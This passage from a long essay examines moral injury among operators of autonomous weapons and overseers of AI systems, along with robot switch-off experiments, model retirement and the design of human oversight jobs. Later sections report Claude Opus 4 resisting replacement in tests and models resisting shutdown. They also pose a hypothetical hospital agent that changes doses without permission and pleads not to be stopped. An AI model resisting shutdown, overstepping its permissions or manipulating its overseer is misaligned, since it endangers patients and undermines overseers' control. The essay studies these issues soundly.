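2. Armed forces have a duty to protect their members from moral injury.
3. Autonomous weapons would release people from the killing.
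4. So armed forces have a duty to use autonomous weapons in place of soldiers.

Alexander reads them as concluding that the replacement is ethically imperative, but in their own summary they leave it as a question. They ask whether the weapons would prevent moral injury better than similar measures, and whether they might damage soldiers' characters in another way, through moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. They see "problematic trade-offs" between moral injury and moral deskilling.

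The philosopher Bradley Strawser made a similar argument for drones in a 2010 paper. He held that armed forces have a duty to protect people whose actions are justified, and so a duty to use drones. He was thinking mainly of protection from physical harm, and the newer argument extends the duty to protecting a soldier's conscience.

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst and former soldier, gives a simpler version in his 2018 book *Army of None*, which Alexander quotes. If machines did the killing, fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury, and on purely utilitarian grounds that would be better. Scharre does not consider this reason enough to use the weapons. He thinks someone should bear the moral burden of war, and asks "what sort of people would we be" if we handed it to machines. One could add that a country whose wars trouble nobody may start them more readily.

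But someone other than a 20-year-old operator could bear the burden. It seems unfair to make her suffer so that the rest of the country can think well of itself, when the politicians who chose the war and the voters who elected them could take the burden more seriously.

### Who is at risk, and what they are owed

The American veterans' survey supports only a weak form of the claim that killing causes moral injury. Moral injury was most common among veterans whose worst event was their own act or failure to act, but many of those events will not have been killings. Autonomous weapons would also leave other causes of moral injury in place, such as when a soldier's headquarters refuses to send a helicopter for a wounded civilian.

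Devitt shares the assumption that militaries should reduce the conditions that cause moral injury, but acknowledges that it is controversial. An absolute pacifist, who believes all killing is wrong, would expect every soldier who kills to suffer. Devitt assumes instead that some wars are just, and that a state fighting one should make sure its soldiers understand why.

Even in a just war, the duty to protect soldiers has limits. Suppose an autonomous weapon kills a family by mistake, and a drone crew would have made the same mistake. If the crew would have felt guilty and the officer who activated the weapon feels nothing, the weapon has prevented a moral injury without saving anyone's life. If the weapon makes more such mistakes than the crew would, more civilians die so that soldiers can keep their peace of mind. No plausible duty to soldiers requires that. The argument therefore works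 only if the weapons are at least as good as people at sparing civilians. An army could also prevent some moral injuries by checking its target lists more carefully, which would save lives.

### Does removing the trigger remove the sense of authorship?

The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* responds to critics who fear that nobody would be responsible for a wrongful attack. It argues that a human operator must activate each weapon, so the operator is responsible for using it, and commanders are responsible for what their forces do.

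This defence of autonomous weapons is hard to reconcile with the argument that they protect operators from moral injury. If the operator is responsible enough to answer for civilian deaths, she has a reason to feel responsible for them. Supporters can reply that people often feel less responsible than they officially are. But then the weapon protects her only by making her underestimate her part in the deaths.

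Experiments suggest that an officer who uses an autonomous weapon might not underestimate her responsibility by much. Women who ordered electric shocks said they felt highly responsible. People mostly thought they had caused a computer's action if they had specified it, but not if they had let the computer choose. By analogy, an officer who sends a weapon to destroy one particular radar station may feel that she destroyed it. If she lets a weapon attack any armoured vehicle it finds within 20 kilometres over the next six hours, she may feel less connected to each attack. Nobody has tested this with real weapons.

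In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz discuss an old case of guilt at a distance, that of Claude Eatherly, who flew the aircraft that checked the weather over Hiroshima before another crew dropped the atomic bomb. Eatherly later spoke of terrible guilt. The philosopher Günther Anders, who corresponded with him, feared that modern technology could use people "like screws in a machine" in acts they could not picture. The American journalist William Bradford Huie disputed Eatherly's story in a 1964 book, so the case is weaker than its fame suggests. It still shows that a small part in a killing can become central to how someone describes his life.

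The veterans' survey gives a rough idea of what is at stake. About 19 in 100 people had moral injury when their worst event was their own act or failure, compared with about 5 in 100 when they had only witnessed it. Imagine 100 operators whose weapon has killed civilians. If all of them see themselves as witnesses, about 5 would be injured. If a third see the deaths as their own doing, the number is nearly twice as high:

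33 × 0.19 + 67 × 0.05 ≈ 10

The percentages come from veterans' experiences of every kind, so this is an illustration, not a forecast. It suggests that autonomous weapons could reduce moral injury but not end it, and that the effect depends heavily on how operators see their own part. Total moral injury could still rise if the weapons made attacks so cheap that armies carried out many more.

### Alexander's reply: moral enmeshment

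Alexander, a Navy chaplain, argues that operators may become "enmeshed" with the weapon, so that they feel morally responsible for what it does on its own. He supports this with an idea from the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who held that people and the things they use form a "collective". When a chimpanzee knocks down a banana with a stick, Latour says the chimpanzee and the stick together reach the banana.

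Alexander gives the example of a Marine who fires a rifle and can no longer control the bullet. The wind may move it, or someone may step in front of it, but he still feels responsible for anyone it hits. An operator might similarly feel responsible for what an autonomous weapon does after she can no longer control it.

But a bullet goes roughly where the Marine aimed, whereas an autonomous weapon may attack someone its operator never considered. Latour's idea is also about how to describe action, and it doesn't predict who will feel guilty. Someone who sees herself as part of a collective might feel less guilt because she shares the act with the rest of it. Alexander grants that the idea is not an "unassailable argument".

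His evidence on attachment is more concrete. American bomb disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan gave their robots names and genders. Some held funeral-like rituals for destroyed robots, asked that a damaged robot be repaired with its own parts, or, on rare occasions, risked their lives to protect one. These are anecdotes, and they concern machines that save soldiers' lives. People can also be fond of a machine without feeling guilty about what it does, just as they can be fond of a colleague and still blame him for a mistake.

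A study by Victoria Groom and colleagues, which Alexander cites in support of his view, is partly evidence against it. They write that a robot under a person's remote control can feel like part of that person, but that people respond to autonomous robots much as they respond to other people. If so, operators should feel less at one with an autonomous weapon than with a drone. They might see the weapon as a comrade who did something terrible, and feel betrayed rather than guilty.

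Alexander's most persuasive comparison, with a company commander, shows that people can feel responsible for choices they did not make. Marines in the field make their own decisions, but their commander feels responsible for what they do and may be legally accountable if one of them commits a war crime. However, when a Marine murders a prisoner, the commander can be angry with the murderer, and a court can punish him. When an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, the officer who activated it has no guilty subordinate to blame, so she may blame herself more than the commander would.

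Alexander also points out that operators may reflect on their actions long after the war, even if the technology kept them detached at the time. Someone who believes that machines should never decide to kill would violate her own beliefs just by activating one. Jai Galliott, who co-wrote *A Taste of Armageddon*, suggested in 2018 that people may be morally injured because the weapon takes the decision away from them. If an operator cannot make the weapon follow her own judgement of what is just, her experience is close to moral distress in Jameton's sense.

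All of this is theoretical, and Alexander calls his own article a "theoretical exploration". He says the only relevant data come from drone crews, among whom the evidence of unusual harm is mixed. His 2024 dissertation, *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Potential of Moral Injury*, notes that nobody had comprehensively studied the people who would use these weapons. The reply shows that the protection argument might fail, but it gives no estimate of how many operators would be affected.

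### Swarms and remorse without fault

In a drone swarm, many small aircraft follow simple local rules and coordinate with one another while a person supervises the group. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) reviews the ethics of these human-swarm teams, mainly in disaster response. Longo rejects the common assumption that operators suffer less as they become more distant and have less control. He lists three dangers, drawing on work by Tine Molendijk and colleagues.

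Operators who receive a constant stream of information may believe they control more than they do. If an enemy jams the sensors, or reports from the ground contradict the screen, operators can suddenly feel powerless just when they most need to act. They may feel "tragic remorse" even if they broke no rule and nobody holds them responsible. If they doubt that the system's criteria are fair, they may stop trusting the organisation that told them to rely on it.

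Suppose a swarm searches a town after an earthquake and sorts casualties by urgency. The operator follows the procedure and sends the rescue team to the street the swarm ranked first. A woman dies under rubble in another street, where the sensors could not detect her. The operator made no error, but he may keep thinking about that street and ask why his employer bought a system that misses people indoors. A military operator could react the same way to the death of someone a swarm killed.

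Operators could feel even more powerless if software decides how much control they have. Some researchers want software to estimate an operator's workload from brain activity, heart rate and eye movements, and to give the swarm more autonomy when the operator seems overloaded. Longo warns that operators may not understand why control has shifted. An operator who lost control during a fatal attack might never know whether she could have prevented it.

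Longo's report is a selective review of other people's work and contains no new measurements. The dangers he lists are plausible and useful for writing survey questions, but they do not show that swarm operators suffer more moral injury than drone crews.

### The opposite worry: losing restraint

Unlike Alexander, who fears that operators will feel too much, Güneysu fears in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* that they will feel too little. He builds on the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who applied the idea of deskilling to soldiers' morals. Following Aristotle, she holds that people acquire virtues by practising them. A soldier learns restraint by facing hard cases and sometimes holding fire. If a machine handles those cases, experienced soldiers get out of practice and recruits never learn it.

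Güneysu combines this with the psychologist Herbert Kelman's 1973 account of how ordinary people take part in massacres. Kelman's three causes were authorisation, routinisation and dehumanisation. Güneysu expects autonomous weapons to produce all three. Soldiers would come to treat a successful weapon as an authority, so its choices would seem justified. They would check its results as a routine, and they would see the dead only as numbers. The measured rate of moral injury could then fall because the weapons had made soldiers worse people.

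Güneysu's main example is Israel's war in Gaza, where he sees early signs of moral deskilling in soldiers' ridicule of the dead. He accepts that further research must establish how much of the dehumanisation is due to AI. The example is weak for other reasons too. One soldier he mentions recorded the demolition of a building as a birthday present for his two-year-old daughter, which has no evident connection with targeting software. Anger after the Hamas attack, permissive rules and years of occupation could also explain such behaviour. Lavender was also not an autonomous weapon, since people still approved its targets, though this difference may have been small in practice. Molendijk, in a profile by Radboud University (2026), says there is no meaningful human control when someone has only 20 seconds to check a target.

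He also cites American "signature strikes", in which drone crews attacked unidentified people because their behaviour matched a pattern associated with terrorists. Some of these strikes hit weddings. Güneysu infers that weapons without a human decision-maker would do worse, but one could equally infer that human judgement was a weak safeguard.

The theologian Nigel Biggar replies that soldiers who work with AI will be "differently skilled" rather than deskilled. Güneysu answers that being differently skilled can include being less skilled, which is true but does not show that the new skills will be worse. Vallor herself has written that technology may destroy some moral skills and encourage others. Someone who decides where and when to release an autonomous weapon must consider who might enter the area, how the weapon could fail, and when to call it back. These are also moral judgements,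 and that person may have more time to make them than a soldier at a checkpoint.

In *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, Manabrata Guha and Jai Galliott go further and question whether deskilling is the right concept for these weapons, although they consider the issue of moral skill critically important. Güneysu reports that they call Vallor's expectation speculative. He responds that researchers have documented deskilling in civilian jobs such as nursing, so one should expect it in armed forces too. This makes his worry reasonable, but losing clinical skills does not necessarily make a nurse less compassionate.

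A better reply is that killing is a poor way to practise restraint. Some execution staff grew used to the work, and Yehor, the Ukrainian company commander, stopped seeing Russians as human during a long war. An army that spared people such experiences might preserve more of their moral judgement than it lost, if it gave them hard cases in training and let them refuse real missions. It is unknown whether training can replace experience in this way, and the case of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots had mostly monitored automated aircraft, is a reason for caution.

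### Who might carry the injury instead

If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and kills 30 passengers, it may have spared a pilot moral injury, but several other people could still suffer it.

The commander who chose where and when to use an autonomous weapon, and accepted its error rate, probably has the most reason to feel responsible, particularly if she activated it herself. One commander might also release dozens of weapons and so bear responsibility that many crews once shared. Fewer people would then be at risk of moral injury, but the risk to each might be higher.

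The programmers who trained the weapon to recognise vehicles may learn of the bus from the news. They were far from the attack and worked in a large team, so they could easily pass responsibility to others. But a programmer who had reported that the software confused buses with troop carriers, and whose manager had ignored her, could feel both guilty and betrayed. A maintainer who loaded the explosives or cleaned the camera would have played a part like Eatherly's, and might wonder whether a smear on the lens had caused the error.

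Witnesses might include the first soldiers to reach the bus, the analysts who review the recording, and pilots. Enemark (2025) discusses plans for AI-enabled armed drones that would fly alongside crewed aircraft, and warns that a person may be unable to control the drones adequately or take responsibility for an injustice they cause. A pilot flying beside such a drone could see it attack the bus and be unable to stop it in time.

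Each witness is probably at less risk than someone who blames herself for what she did, but there may be many more witnesses. No survey of moral injury seems to have included programmers or maintainers of autonomous weapons, so all these risks are inferred.

### A study that could decide the matter

Berntsen, Kischel and Husmann conclude in *Autonomous Weapons and Soldier Morale* that there is too little evidence to assess how autonomous weapons affect soldiers, and they call for a large study that follows people over time. A useful study would compare units that have similar missions but use different weapons: remotely piloted weapons, supervised autonomous weapons, and weapons that nobody supervises after activation. If an army introduced autonomous weapons in stages and randomly chose which units received them first, it would be easier to attribute differences between units to the weapons.

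Researchers would need to question people before they first used the weapons and for at least ten years afterwards, even if they left the service. They would also need to include commanders, programmers, maintainers and witnesses as well as operators. A questionnaire such as the MIOS could measure symptoms, and people could also say whether they saw each event as something they did, failed to stop or only watched. Researchers should also ask separately about different kinds of violent event, as Colon Rivera and colleagues did with drone crews.

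The study would also have to be large. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in moral injury from 19 to 10 percent among exposed people, researchers would need roughly this many exposed people in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.19 × 0.81 + 0.10 × 0.90) / (0.19 − 0.10)² ≈ 240

If about 45 percent of people are exposed, as in the veterans' survey, each group would need more than 500 people. Few armed forces are likely to have that many people using autonomous weapons soon, so several countries might have to pool their data.

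Researchers could not tell from symptoms alone whether people had been spared moral injury or had stopped caring. They would also need records of civilian deaths and a test of moral judgement, such as asking people whether the same attack would be wrong if an enemy had carried it out.

| Result in units with autonomous weapons | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer cases across all the groups, no increase in civilian deaths, and moral judgement unchanged | The weapons lightened the burden |
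| Fewer cases among operators, but more among commanders, programmers or witnesses | The burden moved |
| Fewer cases, but people more often excuse attacks they would condemn in an enemy | The weapons hid the problem, or made it worse |

Laboratory work could begin sooner. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* tested whether an AI's "moral behavior" affected the choices and sense of agency of cadets playing drone operators, who decided whether to attack when enemies were present and bystanders were at risk. In a follow-up, the AI could choose the target after a cadet had activated it. Researchers could then ask the cadet, "Who killed the bystanders?" and repeat the question a year later, since the answer may change.

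## Shutting down or deleting AI systems

An engineer may find it distressing to shut down an AI system, even though she is not killing a person. Suppose her employer tells her to shut down a companion chatbot that several thousand lonely people talk to every evening, and to delete every copy. She might be upset because she believes the chatbot can be harmed, or because she has worked on it for three years and will miss it. She might also worry about the users, some of whom have told the company they have nobody else to talk to.

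Only some of this could become moral injury, which requires an event that violated her deep moral beliefs. If she believes that the chatbot can suffer, deleting it could violate her belief that it is wrong to harm the innocent. She doesn't have to be right about the chatbot, because moral injury depends on what she believes. Even if she doesn't believe the chatbot can suffer, her concern for the users could lead to moral injury if she concludes that she abandoned vulnerable people.

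Missing the chatbot is grief, which does not by itself violate a moral belief. It might contribute to moral injury if she felt she owed the chatbot loyalty, but then she would already be close to believing that the chatbot can be wronged.

### Robots that ask to stay on

*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) studied how people switch off a robot. Each participant played a code-breaking game for eight minutes with iCat, a small robot with a movable face. The robot gave either clever or poor suggestions and was either polite or pushy. Participants were told that switching it off would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told the participant to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on. Its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial, like that of the computer HAL in the film *2001*.

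All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off. The eight people with the clever, polite robot took 34.5 seconds on average, compared with 11.8 seconds for the eleven with the pushy robot that gave poor advice. Both groups were small, and their times varied widely. Every participant heard the robot beg, so the experiment can't show whether begging made anyone hesitate.

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested whether people are less willing to switch off a robot that is sociable or that objects. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A voice from a loudspeaker then told them they could switch the robot off if they liked. For 43 of them, Nao objected and said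 it was scared.

Thirteen of those 43 people (30 percent) left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. People who did switch off an objecting robot waited 10 seconds on average before trying, about twice as long as those whose robot stayed silent. Some of those who left Nao on said they felt sorry for it or did not want to act against its will. Others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of pressing the wrong thing, so not all 13 can be counted as moral refusals.

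The waiting times are even harder to interpret. People waited 14.4 seconds to switch off the robot when a businesslike one objected, but only 6.2 seconds when the objection came from one that had joked and talked about itself. Horstmann and colleagues had expected people to hesitate longest over the chatty robot. They suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the businesslike robot's earlier behaviour. If so, people may have paused out of surprise rather than pity.

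The 2007 participants all obeyed an instruction, while those in 2018 had a choice. The comparison is loose because the robots and tasks also differed, but it fits the evidence that orders make it easier for people to do things they are reluctant to do.

The way a shutdown looks also affects how people describe it. In *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025), 40 students sorted screws for about two minutes next to an industrial robot arm that moved as if it were interested, and then switched it off. The motors cut out at once for 20 of the students, while the other 20 saw the arm slowly fold itself up first. Seventeen students in the first group described the shutdown in negative terms, such as "dying", compared with three in the second. Most of the second group said the arm had gone to sleep or returned to its place.

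Both arms lost power, and the students rated the folding one as more lifelike. A designer could therefore make a shutdown more comfortable for the person doing it without changing what happens to the machine.

Guilt is closer to moral injury than hesitation is. Oberlender and Erel report that people who destroyed a small robot with a hammer in an experiment felt guilt and shame when the robot had seemed clever. Horstmann and colleagues, describing similar work, note that most participants giggled or laughed as they hit the robot, perhaps to release tension.

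None of these experiments measured moral injury, and the three switch-off studies recorded people's reactions to a machine they had met only minutes earlier. Comparable work with language models is hard to find. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment on how people feel when a chatbot replies to their goodbye, but a user who leaves a conversation has not shut anything down. A language model could make a far more personal plea than Nao did by referring to months of conversations.

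### Soldiers and bomb-disposal robots

Soldiers may rely on the same robot for months. The American researcher Julie Carpenter interviewed 23 US bomb-disposal personnel for her 2013 doctoral thesis. They described frustration, anger and sometimes sadness when a robot was destroyed, but said these feelings did not affect their work. In a passage quoted by Alexander, Carpenter describes the robot as a "critical doppelganger" or extension of the operator's physical self, and says personnel may also form "pseudo-relationships" with it. Losing the robot may make a soldier feel exposed if he thinks of it as his own hands, or mourn if he thinks of it as a teammate.

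Alexander uses soldiers' attachment to bomb-disposal robots to support his idea of moral enmeshment, but it is better evidence of grief than of moral injury. Teams send in the robot so that a bomb destroys a machine instead of a person, and few soldiers would think that wrong. A soldier is more likely to suffer moral injury if he hesitates to send the robot and a colleague dies as a result.

### How companies retire a model

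When a company retires a language model, it usually stops offering the model to the public but may keep the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. The company can use the weights to run the model again, so retirement is often reversible.

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Staff also interview each model before retiring it, record its preferences about future models, and store the record with the weights. The company does not promise to act on those preferences. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement but asked for more support for users who had come to value particular models. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*,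 wrote that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the policy. Some users value a particular model, and researchers want to study old ones. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against being replaced and sometimes misbehaved to avoid it when it had no other option. Anthropic's last reason, which it calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

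Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process, in January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to it, and the company gave it a newsletter after it expressed interest in sharing its "musings". In its interview, the model described itself as "at peace" with retirement. Anthropic cautions that the context of the interview can bias such answers, and says it remains uncertain about its models' moral status. The Decoder complained in a headline that Anthropic could not stop humanising its models.

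Scholars also disagree about whether AI systems have moral status. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, in which case deleting a language model does not wrong it. The philosophers Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and their co-authors argued in 2024 that there was a realistic possibility that some AI systems would soon be conscious or have interests of their own. Interviewing a model cannot settle the question, because a system that has learned to write like a person could give the same answers whether or not it felt anything.

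Keeping the weights helps an engineer who is worried about harming a model, because she can truthfully tell herself that she has not destroyed it, but doing so helps the model's users much less.

### Users' grief and the missing staff

OpenAI removed its model GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back within days after protests. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so this was hundreds of thousands of people. Software developers could still use some versions of the model.

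*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the August protest against OpenAI's removal of a model. About 27 percent expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work and other tasks. One person wrote, "I lost Solace today." Posts that used the strongest language about lost choice were more likely to frame the protest in terms of rights, which suggests that people objected to how OpenAI removed the model as well as to losing it.

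For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and used another OpenAI model to sort them. Among the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 29 percent mentioned users' rights, and 28 percent mentioned the lack of an equal replacement. All these posts carried the campaign's hashtag, so they can't show how common such feelings were among users in general. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts.

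These users were mostly describing their own loss, and some felt that the company had wronged them. Their grief and anger is little evidence of how the staff who carried out the decision felt, and neither Lai nor Wu studied those staff. Anthropic says that people inside the company were fond of Opus 3, but doesn't say whether retiring it upset anyone. Wu quotes an OpenAI employee, known online as Roon, who called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" in November 2025 and added, "I hope it dies soon." The post was later deleted. Some staff may therefore be relieved to retire a model, though one remark can't represent a workforce.

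Staff who do suffer may do so mainly on the users' behalf. An employee might read hundreds of messages from grieving people and argue unsuccessfully for a longer notice period. She would then feel moral distress, which could turn into moral injury if she later learned that a user had harmed himself. This is an inference from what is known about other jobs.

*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of online communities, found that people who ended their relationship with a chatbot themselves had a greater sense of closure. People who thought a change to their chatbot could be reversed got stuck trying to fix it. Keeping a model's weights may therefore comfort a company's engineers but prolong some users' distress by giving them hope that the model will return.

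### A dangerous system that pleads

Suppose an overseer in a hospital is watching an AI agent that manages drug orders, and the agent starts changing doses without permission. Before she presses the button that will stop it, the agent sends her a message saying that it is frightened, that it was only trying to help the patients, and that she is about to kill it.

*The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that experimenters have already got models to resist shutdown under controlled conditions. It also points out that a model's output has no effect until a program acts on it, so engineers can limit the damage by restricting what the program may do. But a model's plea to be kept running can work even if the program may do very little, because it only has to persuade the overseer.

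If she hesitates, more patients may get the wrong dose. Most people who hesitated in the robot experiments did so for seconds, so the bigger worry is the 30 percent who left Nao on. But they had no pressing reason to switch it off, while she has patients to protect, so presumably far fewer overseers would refuse. Attachment could make refusal more likely. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional warmth can lead users to oppose its retirement, which makes attachment a safety concern.

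An AI agent's plea not to be shut down should barely change its operator's mind about whether it can be harmed, because models learn from human writing, in which many people beg for their lives. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) describes tests in which a small model chooses between continuing and stopping, and warns that choosing to continue does not demonstrate a self-preservation motive.

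Suppose she thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the agent has interests. She also thinks that an agent with interests would plead 60 percent of the time, and an agent without them 50 percent. After the plea, the chance that it has interests is:

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 0.12, or 12 percent.

The figures are invented, but the plea will be weak evidence whenever both kinds of agent would plead about equally often. She may, however, be able to check what the agent writes about other people. If it writes that stopping it will interrupt a patient's infusion, she should send a nurse to the bedside.

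She should press the button even if the agent does have interests, because it is endangering patients and the hospital can keep a copy and decide later whether to run it again. Like Nina, who approved a strike that she knew would probably kill a driver, she would be overriding a claim for a good reason. Regret would be understandable, but she would have no reason to condemn herself.

Indifference could also do harm. If a plea is weak evidence that a system has interests, calm acceptance is also weak evidence that it has none, especially when developers have trained it to be calm. Anthropic wants to train models to relate more positively to being replaced, partly for safety, and the Qwen researchers tried to shift their model towards accepting shutdown. If such systems have no interests, this training spares overseers needless distress. If they do have interests, the training removes the protests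 while the shutdowns continue, and overseers may feel untroubled when they should be questioning what they do.

An overseer who shuts down dozens of agents a week may tell herself that each one is only a program. That could be moral disengagement, or it could be true. The same uncertainty makes it harder to help an overseer who is troubled afterwards. A chaplain can't honestly assure her that the agent felt nothing, because experts disagree about whether it could feel, but he can tell her which patients were in danger while it was running.

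## What the evidence suggests for human oversight jobs

Employers need overseers who care about the people a system might harm, but they should also avoid damaging the overseers' health, and these aims can conflict. An overseer who feels nothing may approve whatever the software recommends, while one who blames herself for every death may break down or freeze when she needs to act.

Devitt leaves it to each country to decide how much of the harm its operators should experience, but she calls it negligent to build AI systems without considering their effect on operators. She suggests that software could limit how long people watch disturbing footage, or divide the footage among a team whose members together see all of it. That would spare each person some distress, but people who see less of what they have done can more easily ignore it.

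However, much of what harms overseers does not improve their judgement. Employers can end twelve-hour shifts and stop blaming overseers for designers' mistakes without making overseers less careful with lives. Employers face harder choices about distress that alerts overseers to something important, such as an officer's distress at seeing children's bicycles outside a house on the target list.

Employers can relieve burnout by adding staff, and moral distress by giving staff more authority. To prevent moral injury, they can be honest about the purpose and risks of the work beforehand and allocate blame fairly afterwards. *Moral injury prevention and intervention* (Williamson, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who feel unprepared for their role are at greater risk. It recommends that senior staff lead frank conversations about what may happen and how people may react. These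 conversations should also cover what nobody should accept, such as bullying, and what to do about it. False reassurance stops working when someone learns the truth, as the analyst Bennet Miller did when the name of a man his team had supposedly killed reappeared on the strike list.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Whether blame is fair depends on what the overseer was able to do. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that an overseer can reliably reduce risks only if she meets four conditions. These conditions apply to the hospital overseer whose AI agent starts changing drug doses.

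The person overseeing a hospital's prescribing agent needs causal power, which here means a stop button that actually stops the orders. She also needs epistemic access, or enough knowledge to recognise the danger and choose a response, though she need not understand everything about the agent. She needs self-control, which is the ability to decide on an action and carry it through. She may lack it if she is severely short of sleep, or if her job is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to prevent harm. If the hospital judged her by how fast prescriptions went out, it would give her a reason to ignore dangerous ones.

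Sterz and colleagues hold that anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. They sum up their account as follows:

Effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

Better job design cannot guarantee a lower rate of moral injury. If an employer improves the job until all four conditions hold, the overseer will prevent more harm, but she will also be more to blame for any harm she lets through. She would be less to blame in the unimproved job, but she may feel guilty anyway and the public may blame her. The improved job is still better, because fewer people get hurt and any guilt she feels is more likely to match her actual responsibility.

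Some critics doubt that people can meet the conditions at all. Ben Green, whose analysis of 41 policy documents Sterz and colleagues discuss, wants evidence that people can supervise a system before governments rely on them to do it. Companies often introduce AI because they expect it to outperform human experts, then ask the same experts to catch its mistakes. If nobody can do the job, better working conditions will not fix that, and the overseer will mainly be there to take the blame. The employer should then change the system or stop using it.

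### Evidence for particular job features

Nobody seems to have tested whether any job feature affects moral injury in people who oversee AI. In the table below, "tested" means that researchers measured a related outcome, "inferred" means that the evidence comes from other jobs or from individual cases, and "proposed" means that the support is mainly argument.

| Job feature | Evidence | Main drawback |
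| --- | --- | --- |
| Real choice, and time to use it | Tested for felt responsibility | People may feel guiltier when things go wrong |
| Power to stop or refuse | Inferred from nurses and soldiers | Of little use if employers punish it |
| Shared decisions | Proposed for hospital teams | Can dilute responsibility |
| Limits on exposure | Inferred from content moderators | Can hide consequences |
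| Rotation | Proposed | May expose more people |
| Feedback on outcomes | Inferred from research on motivation | Bad news can itself cause injury |
| Debriefing | Tested after traumatic events, with poor results for the generic kind | May do harm |
| Confidential care | Inferred from drone crews | Can conflict with safety |
| Investigation that reaches designers and commanders | Proposed, with support from accident cases | Slow, and may stay secret |

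#### Choice, time and the power to stop

The most direct evidence on choice is the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, in which people with only one option felt less responsible for a crash. This finding supports letting overseers choose when more than one option is reasonable.

Time is harder to judge. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked small groups of psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each:

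20 × 60 / 82 ≈ 15 seconds per answer

Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the kinds of answer the AI tended to get wrong. They also wanted a clear role, a meaningful contribution and contact with other overseers. For exam marking, an employer might reasonably let software pick out the doubtful cases. In targeting, an unchecked file may lead to a death that no person considered, so it would be better to slow the queue enough for people to check every file.

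Overseers can also use their time better by judging a case before they see the AI's answer. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think first seems to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendation somewhat, although people like such systems less.

An overseer may have the authority to stop a system but no effective way to do it. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for such cases, which include a broken stop button or a workplace that ignores what the overseer does. They also warn that overseers may let a bad output through if overriding it means writing a report. An employer could reduce this bias by asking for a short written reason for approvals too. Changing the paperwork won't be enough for soldiers, who may face prosecution for refusing an order.

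Williamson and colleagues recommend fair, confidential complaints procedures that protect people from retaliation. Some of the evidence they cite for open reporting comes from a study of bullying in the hospitality industry, where the work is very different from targeting.

#### Sharing the burden

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers advised hospital teams to make difficult decisions together at regular, documented meetings with senior clinicians. They expected this to protect staff when patients did badly. Shared responsibility can also help people disengage, as it does in execution teams. An execution team divides up a task after someone else has decided, whereas each member of a good hospital meeting hears the whole case and can object. It would make sense for overseers to share the evidence and the decision, and to record who disagreed.

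Surveys of content moderators give mixed support for limiting exposure to disturbing material. Limits make the most sense for images that nobody needs to see to make a decision. For example, if software can establish that a strike destroyed a vehicle, an analyst may not need to watch the driver die, though someone should still find out who was in the vehicle.

Rotation should help attention, which declines during a long watch. Its effect on moral injury could go either way. Suppose 20 fatal errors get through in a year, divided equally among four permanent overseers. If the employer rotates the job among 20 people instead, each might approve one error. If one error is as harmful as five, and the American veterans' rate of 19 percent for people's own acts and failures applies, the expected numbers of moral injuries are:

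Four overseers: 4 × 0.19 ≈ 0.8

Twenty overseers: 20 × 0.19 = 3.8

Rotation would then cause three more injuries. It would work better if the risk of injury rose steeply with each further error, but no study of overseers shows whether the risk rises that way.

#### After something goes wrong

Sterz and colleagues cite a model from work psychology in which feedback helps to make a job motivating and satisfying. Feedback could also correct an overseer's mistakes. The employer should tell overseers about the harm they prevented as well as the harm they missed. Otherwise Nina, who caught 30 of the 100 wrong recommendations in the earlier example, might hear only about the other 70. It is unknown whether this would protect her, and learning that a particular man died because of her approval could itself cause moral injury.

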